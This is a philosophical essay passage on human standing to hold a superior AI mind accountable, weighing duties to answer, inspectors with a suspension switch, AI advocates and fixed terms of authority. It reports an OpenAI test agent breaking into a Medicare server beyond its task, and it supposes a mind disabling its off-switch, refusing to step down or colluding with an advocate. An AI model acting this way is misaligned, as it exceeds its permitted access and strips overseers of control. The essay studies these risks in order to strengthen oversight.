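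Washington's advice would be even harder to follow under a superior mind, because an opportunity might never come, even for the gardener's children and grandchildren. But his worry about sympathy would also be more serious, because if the mind could do as it liked, a protest would succeed only if the mind chose to listen. Du Bois's answer still works, though, because a demand differs from a plea in content as well as in how it succeeds. "You owe us this water" is still a demand even if the listener is strong enough to refuse.

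A passage in Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) describes oppressed people who demand the justice "they know they deserve" even when the evidence suggests that they won't get it, and who affirm their equal status by doing so. The word "know" matters because protest can express a person's standing only if the person already has it. A man who believes he is the rightful king of France may keep up his self-respect by writing to the president every week to demand the crown, but his letters don't give him any claim to it.

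Protesters also need some self-respect to begin with. Vasanthakumar (2026), in *Repairing Self-Respect*, argues that oppression can damage its victims' self-respect so badly that they may have to repair it before they can really resist. Repair can also help them live well under oppression, which they may not see end. People who grew up under a superior mind might come to think that complaining was silly even if nobody had humiliated them, simply because every time they checked, the mind had known better. Boxill's reason for protesting would then mean little to them.

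### Rightful and accepted authority

Darwall can explain why the gardener's position differs from the would-be king's. He separates authority *de jure*, which someone rightfully has, from authority *de facto*, which exists when people treat someone as having it. After a coup, the generals may have *de facto* authority, while the elected president, now in exile, has the only rightful claim to office. The would-be king has neither sort of authority. If the superior mind refuses to acknowledge the gardener's authority, she lacks it *de facto* but may still have it *de jure*.

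The distinction doesn't prove that she has standing. Darwall points out that sceptics can agree that morality purports to have authority over everyone and still doubt that it does. A superior mind could be such a sceptic. But its refusal to acknowledge her standing would be no better evidence against it than the generals' refusal to acknowledge the president is against the president's authority.

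Humphries thinks respect requires more than the right attitude. He describes a newcomer in a country whose rules reserve food and shelter for citizens. Every citizen sincerely believes she should be treated equally, and many have tried to change the rules, but she still gets nothing. Humphries concludes that she lacks recognition respect, because having it largely consists in standing in certain social relations, including actually being able to hold others to account. A mind that sincerely believed it owed the gardener an explanation, but ran the region so that nobody could ask for one, would not give her this kind of respect.

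Darwall could accept most of this. Humphries describes what someone needs before we can say that others respect her. But the newcomer is *entitled* to that respect before she gets it; otherwise, the rules that keep it from her wouldn't be wrong.

### Are the enslaved a fair comparison?

Boxill's argument, like most of the best arguments for hopeless protest, comes from the experience of people whose oppressors had no superior abilities. This matters most in the case of slavery. Slave owners had the law, the guns and the money, but they were no wiser than the people they enslaved. A superior mind, however, might really be more able than humans.

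Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and campaigned against it, could refute slave owners partly by making a speech, because the speech was evidence against the claim that Black people couldn't reason. A person couldn't refute a superintelligence this way, however brilliant the speech, because the superintelligence could agree that people reason and still point out that it reasons far better.

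As Buccola describes it, Douglass thought human beings have rights because they can reason, understand morality, choose how to act, and think of themselves as having a past and a future. Like Darwall's threshold, this basis for rights doesn't depend on how a person's abilities compare with anyone else's, so people would still have rights if a machine had a better memory than they do.

Some opponents of slavery and its legacy saw that the argument for equal rights shouldn't depend on equal ability. In an 1851 speech on women's rights, Sojourner Truth, who had been born into slavery, asked why a woman shouldn't have "her little pint full" even if a man's intellect held a quart. Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of Black people and suspected that Black people were less able, admitted in an 1809 letter that talent was no measure of anyone's rights. He wrote that Isaac Newton's superior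 understanding had not made him lord of other people's persons or property. This is a good principle, though Jefferson didn't live by it.

Complaints between people who really do differ in ability are better evidence. If a father promises to take his seven-year-old daughter to the zoo and forgets, she can tell him that it isn't fair, and he owes her an answer. An adult with a severe learning disability can complain that a care home has taken his radio, and the manager's doctorate doesn't make her any less obliged to answer him. Both demands are valid, even though the people making them couldn't win an argument with the person they address.

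These cases don't show that a demand would remain valid across any gap. The father was once seven, and the manager could lose her abilities in an accident, so neither can regard the other person's situation as wholly foreign. Both also live among adults who would take the complaint seriously if the father or manager didn't. A superior mind might never have been in a position like ours, might not fear ending up in one, and might have no neighbours who would take our complaints seriously. These differences make the mind less likely to listen, but it is much harder to see why they would make it owe people less.

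The experience of slavery supports the claim that people can keep their standing when the powerful neither acknowledge it nor fear them. But it can't show by itself that standing survives a real difference in ability. That claim would have to rest on the cases of the child and the man with the radio, and on an argument like Douglass's.

### What kind of emptiness?

Accounts of speech inspired by Austin show that people's demands may get no uptake. Kukla's version shows how this could happen even when the mind gives people what they want. Humphries adds that without a working way to hold the mind to account, people lack respect as well as results. But neither argument shows that the gardener's demand is invalid, since both are about how others respond to an authority she may already have.

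Hegel's story also concerns the uptake of demands rather than their validity, unless one adds that struggle creates the authority that people want recognized. That addition would invalidate some human demands, but also the demands of every people that was defeated too quickly. Brandom's principle about responsibility does concern validity. It counts against a mind that answers to no one, and against people only if they refuse to answer for the demands they make. His view that authority depends on mutual recognition could weaken human standing more, if a mind that never addressed people could really avoid sharing any practice with them.

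Feinberg shows that a demand that gets uptake isn't empty just because the decision stays the same, since a fair hearing can itself be what someone has a claim to. Boxill shows that a demand can be worth making even without uptake or results, because making it can change what the protester knows about herself. Neither shows that a superior mind owes people anything, and neither does Darwall's distinction. But his distinction does imply that a demand isn't invalid just because nobody has acknowledged it.

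A mind that ignored the gardener could therefore leave her demand unacknowledged and without effect, but it could not make the demand invalid. To do that, it might have to change itself until it could no longer recognise a demand from anyone. Its excuse for ignoring her would then be like that of a driver who was too drunk to see a red light, because it would have caused its own inability.

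## Arrangements that would make a superior mind answer

The market gardener would have a better chance of an answer if people had prepared for complaints like hers before the mind took over the rivers. Its builders might have given it a duty to reply, or given inspectors the power to suspend it. She might have an AI advocate of her own. Or the region might have put the mind in charge for only five years. Each of these four arrangements would restore part of what people lose when they can't sanction a superior mind, check it or follow its reasoning.

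At present, when an AI system does something wrong, its maker answers for it, as OpenAI had to do in Australia in 2026. Nobody expects the system to answer for itself.

### A Medicare portal and an apology

In June 2026, OpenAI internally tested an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, by assigning it to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It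 retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of some program files and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs, but it waited almost another month to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed the agency's public address for reporting security flaws. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

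On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI held a hearing in Sydney. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes the apology with which Kwon began: "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

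Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to contact. He didn't claim this was an adequate excuse. He said that OpenAI would now report incidents before it fully understood them, and that an alarm would go off if a model in training used the internet in ways it wasn't meant to. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

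The committee demanded an explanation, Kwon accepted that he owed one, and the members could judge what he told them. But he was answering for the company, and he could explain why OpenAI had been slow to report the breach much better than why an agent with a research task had broken into a server.

Some people think this is how it should be. When OpenAI's agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face in July, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models and not what OpenAI had done (quoted in The National, 2026). The same complaint fits the Medicare case, since OpenAI ran the agent without the usual safeguards and waited a month to tell anyone.

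Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, makes a similar point about the law. A company is a legal person, but it is made up of human beings, and a court can trace its decisions to some of them. If an AI system were a legal person, its maker could tell victims to sue the system, which might not own anything. Chesterman thinks most states could give AI systems this status, but that none should for now.

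Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, see more use in blaming the system itself. Blame does several valuable things, such as changing how the wrongdoer behaves in future, and they argue that it could still do enough of them when directed at an AI system. This gives us some reason to blame such systems, whether or not they deserve it. Gebru's worry looks like one of the considerations that might outweigh that reason, at least while a company would like the blame to fall elsewhere.

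The Australian hearing also depended on OpenAI's decision to admit the incident. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh said in July that people were "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" to find out what was happening. Laws can remove some of this reliance. Fortune (2026) found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but the European Union gives makers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious ones. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach in November. The government plans a regulator that can test models and penalise companies, and it is considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. HeadTopics'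 *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no existing law and that OpenAI would probably face no consequences.

### When the maker can no longer help

Kwon's answers were worth hearing because OpenAI could still read its agents' records, stop a training run and install an alarm.

Suppose a mind has rewritten itself so many times that the company that made it can no longer understand or correct it. If the mind broke into a hospital's records, the company could still send someone to apologise. But that person would have to ask the mind why it had done so, and could judge its answer no better than the committee could. Nor could they promise that it wouldn't happen again.

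The company would still have to answer for having made the mind. In 1935, scientists working for the sugar industry released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads spread across northern Australia and poisoned the native animals that tried to eat them. Australians can blame the scientists for releasing the toads, and they might have made the industry pay for the damage, but it would have been pointless to demand that anyone call the toads back. A maker's responsibility for a superior mind could likewise shrink to a single past decision, and the people who made that decision would eventually die.

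A maker's authority over the mind ought to shrink too, as a parent's does. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic uses to shape the character of its model Claude, Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude" and gives this as a reason for Claude to place more trust in the company than in its customers. That is reasonable only while Anthropic can still retrain Claude.

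Unlike a cane toad, a superior mind might be able to answer for its actions, and the four arrangements are ways of getting it to do so.

### A duty to answer

The most direct arrangement is to build a mind that has to receive and answer human claims. It might have to record every complaint publicly and reply within thirty days, in words the complainant could understand. It might also have to say what would have changed its decision. For example, a gardener who lost her water would learn that she would have kept it if the valley's wells had been clean, and she could then pay someone to test a well.

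This would get her demand recognized and answered. The answer might still be dishonest, but one that includes what would refute it is easier to check.

AI companies already publish principles for how their models should treat people. Anthropic says Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. For third parties, Claude should give weight to their interests instead. Suppose Claude handles a landlord's letters and a former tenant writes to demand her deposit. Claude should be honest and considerate toward her, but treat any instructions in her letter as information rather than commands.

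Anthropic has a good reason for this rule, because without it anyone could take control of Claude by sending it an email. But the tenant is making a complaint, which is no more an order than the private's complaint about his stolen boots. She is also doing more than pointing out that she would be better off with the money. A model that recognized only instructions and interests would have no category for her claim. Developers could add a third group, of people whose complaints the model must either answer or pass on to somebody who will.

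Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic addresses its constitution mainly to Claude, although what Claude does affects people. He contrasts it with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and which the company describes as "primarily intended for human readers". People can more easily hold a company to principles it wrote for them to read, but those principles don't give them anywhere to take a complaint. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, makes this criticism of Anthropic in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. It finds Anthropic's aspirations sincere but thinks the constitution contains little about how anyone could hold the company to them.

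Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes. AI developers often aim to make systems that follow human intentions, or that are helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think neither aim tells a system enough about what to do when it deals with several parties at once. They also think the usual justifications for these aims are of the wrong kind, because they don't take seriously the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people they affect.

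*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report on which both men worked, describes principles that would set out the scope and character of each party's claims. How these principles are chosen matters because people disagree about morality. Gabriel had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task was to find fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, rather than to discover the true moral principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) is stricter, requiring that the standards an AI system follows be justifiable to each person with a stake in them, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

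The town and the valley might have agreed in advance that drinking water comes before crops, and that anybody who loses a crop gets compensation. The gardener could then judge the mind's reply by a standard she had helped to choose. But the mind could apply these principles perfectly without ever speaking to her, which would treat her claim fairly but give her no way to make it. The arrangement therefore needs both fair principles and a duty to answer, because a mind with only the duty could satisfy it by explaining itself in terms that no one had accepted.

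If the builders succeed, the mind will answer the gardener because they made it that way. One might then doubt that it is recognising her claim at all, since an answering machine also responds to every caller because somebody built it to, and it recognises no one's claim.

Knowing that someone else gave the mind this disposition doesn't tell us whether it recognises people's claims on it. Parents make small boys write thank-you letters, and some of those boys grow up to write them out of gratitude, even though their upbringing explains the habit. We would have to know the mind's reason for answering. If it replied to the gardener only because its rules required a reply within thirty days, it would be a polite foot-avoider. If it replied because it had taken her water and owed her an explanation, it would be recognising her claim. The difference might show if a complaint came from someone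 the rules didn't cover, such as a farmer just over the regional border, because only a mind that recognised such claims would see why he should get an answer too.

The mind would also have to be able to reject invalid claims. If it were built to give in to every human complaint, its doing so would not show that the complaints were valid, just as building it to defer to everyone called Margaret would not show that Margarets had special authority. To recognise valid claims, it has to distinguish them from invalid ones, so its builders must leave it free to decide that some people are asking for things they aren't owed, at the risk that it decides this about nearly everyone.

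Anthropic's experience of training suggests another difficulty, which is that training a model in one narrow habit can affect its whole self-image. This is partly why Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons to Claude rather than impose rules. It worries that a model that always had to recommend professional help, even when this did the person no good, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. A model that had to reply to every complaint might similarly learn to soothe people. Yet Anthropic also accepts that clear rules make violations easier to spot. This is a strong argument for the thirty-day limit, because the gardener can check whether it was met even if she can't tell whether the mind respects her.

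### Inspectors with a switch

A second arrangement would give a human institution the power to inspect the mind and suspend it. People would regain some ability to check what the mind does, and could sanction it if its answer isn't good enough.

The closest existing arrangements are for inspecting companies. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but both commitments are voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, so no one will know for some time how much they reveal.

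Inspectors could do things for the gardener that she couldn't do herself, such as comparing the mind's figures with the valley's meters. But if no human could follow the mind's reasoning, the inspectors couldn't either.

Suspending a mind is also hard when people depend on it. Anthropic wants Claude to comply if Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause, and to voice any disagreement without resisting. Anthropic notes that stopping rarely does harm. This is true of a model that helps people write computer programs, but stopping a mind that ran a region's water in a dry August might do more harm than whatever it had done wrong. The inspectors and the mind would both know this, so the threat of suspension would be credible only if the region had engineers who could run the pumps themselves for a few weeks. Those engineers would get worse at it each year they weren't needed.

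Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine this kind of oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. So the power to suspend Claude already depends partly on how Claude behaves. With a superior mind, that power might depend entirely on the mind's behavior, because a switch the mind could disable would work only as long as the mind let it. People would then have accountability by trust, although it might look like accountability by sanction.

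Such a switch could still express human standing if the mind left it alone because it accepted that the inspectors were entitled to use it. But if the mind's builders had made it indifferent to being switched off, people would have useful control over the mind without its recognizing their standing. In either case, only the inspectors could exercise that standing. They might suspend the mind for their own reasons and never open the gardener's letter, so she would also need a right to make the inspectors answer to her.

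### Advocates, and who watches them

The gardener might do better with an AI system on her side. It could read a nine-hundred-page reply from the mind, look for mistakes and tell her whether to press her complaint.

OpenAI already uses AI systems to check on other AI systems. Information Age reports that its models are helping it search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the one in Australia, and that the search costs more than $500,000 a day. People could never read that much without AI. But the gardener would want a model that worked for her rather than for OpenAI, as these do.

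She would then have to worry that the advocate might make mistakes or might have colluded with the mind at her expense. If she gets a second system to watch the advocate, she will need a third to watch the second. And if she can check the advocate's work herself, it may seem that she never needed an advocate.

This last point is too quick. People hire lawyers to do work they couldn't do themselves, and they still notice when a lawyer misses a deadline. A good advocate could also break its case into pieces a person can check. It might tell the gardener that the mind claims to have closed the wells on 3 June, and show her the public notice, which has 9 June on it. She couldn't have found the discrepancy in nine hundred pages, but she can compare two dates. The chain of checkers can stop there, because she can see the discrepancy for herself. But some of what she wants to know can't be broken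 down like this, such as whether the mind had overlooked another source of water.

Another way to stop the regress is to have several advocates watch one another. They must be independent, and systems from the same company may not be. Fortune reported in September on OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki and run their own message board. Anthropic expects that Claude will sometimes negotiate for one person against another copy of Claude that represents someone else. Barristers from the same chambers represent opposing clients honestly, but they don't have identical minds, and a flaw in one copy of Claude would probably be in the other. Claude also trusts its maker more than it trusts a user. If the same company had built both the gardener's advocate and the mind that took her water, she would have good reason to ask for a different advocate.

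People could supervise the advocate fairly well if it were only a little cleverer than a good human lawyer, but a superior mind could easily outwit it. If the advocate were as able as that mind, people would have two superior minds to hold to account. The experiments on judging stronger systems give little reason to think that people could supervise the advocate just because it claimed to be on their side.

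A ladder of advocates might help, each slightly abler than the one below, which checks it. But errors would accumulate on the way up. Suppose there are ten rungs, and each check has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten are sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The gardener would be relying on a ladder with a two in five chance of a broken rung, and she could only inspect the bottom rung. If the rungs tended to break together, the whole ladder would be sound more often, but when it failed there might be no sound rung left to warn her.

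Even a perfect advocate could end up replacing a person's own standing to hold the superior mind accountable. If she tells the advocate what to complain about, and can drop the complaint or forgive the mind, it speaks for her as a solicitor would. But it might understand what she is owed much better than she does, and begin to make these decisions for her. She would then be a ward again, with the advocate and the mind as guardians who argue about her claims without her.

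### Authority that runs out

The region might instead put the mind in charge of its rivers for five years. The mind's authority would then lapse unless people renewed it, and they could revoke it sooner.

Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* criticises Anthropic's comparison of Claude to an experienced professional whose judgement people trust. People trust doctors partly because a doctor can lose her licence, but Claude has "no license to revoke" and no liability if it makes a bad decision. A fixed term would give a superior mind something like a licence.

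A fixed term would also change who has to make the case. Inspectors need to find a fault before they can fairly suspend the mind, and the mind may be much better at explaining faults away than they are at finding them. When the mind's term ends, a town that couldn't make sense of its reasons for taking the town's water could refuse to renew its authority on that ground alone. The town wouldn't need evidence of wrongdoing, because it wouldn't be accusing the mind of any.

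But people might not be able to refuse renewal. After fifteen years there might be no engineers left who could run the pumps, and voters would then have no safe way to replace the mind. The mind could also campaign for itself, and AI systems have already beaten champion debaters at changing people's opinions. The region could forbid it to campaign, and could hand a different third of the reservoirs to human engineers each year so that they had practice taking over. This would probably waste some water, and people would have to decide in advance to accept the loss.

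The mind might also refuse to step down when its term ends. Revoking its authority would still change what people owed it, even if it kept control of the pumps. The engineers would know from the date whether they had to obey it. They would be obliged to follow an order to close a sluice gate given on the last day of the term, but the same order given a day later would be only advice or a threat.

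Of the four arrangements, this one comes closest to an exercise of human standing, because people who grant and withdraw authority are treating it as theirs to give. But it wouldn't get the gardener her explanation. A minister who loses an election can leave office without saying why he closed the hospital. A mind could likewise give up control of the rivers without explaining what it had done with them, unless its duty to answer for that outlasted its term.
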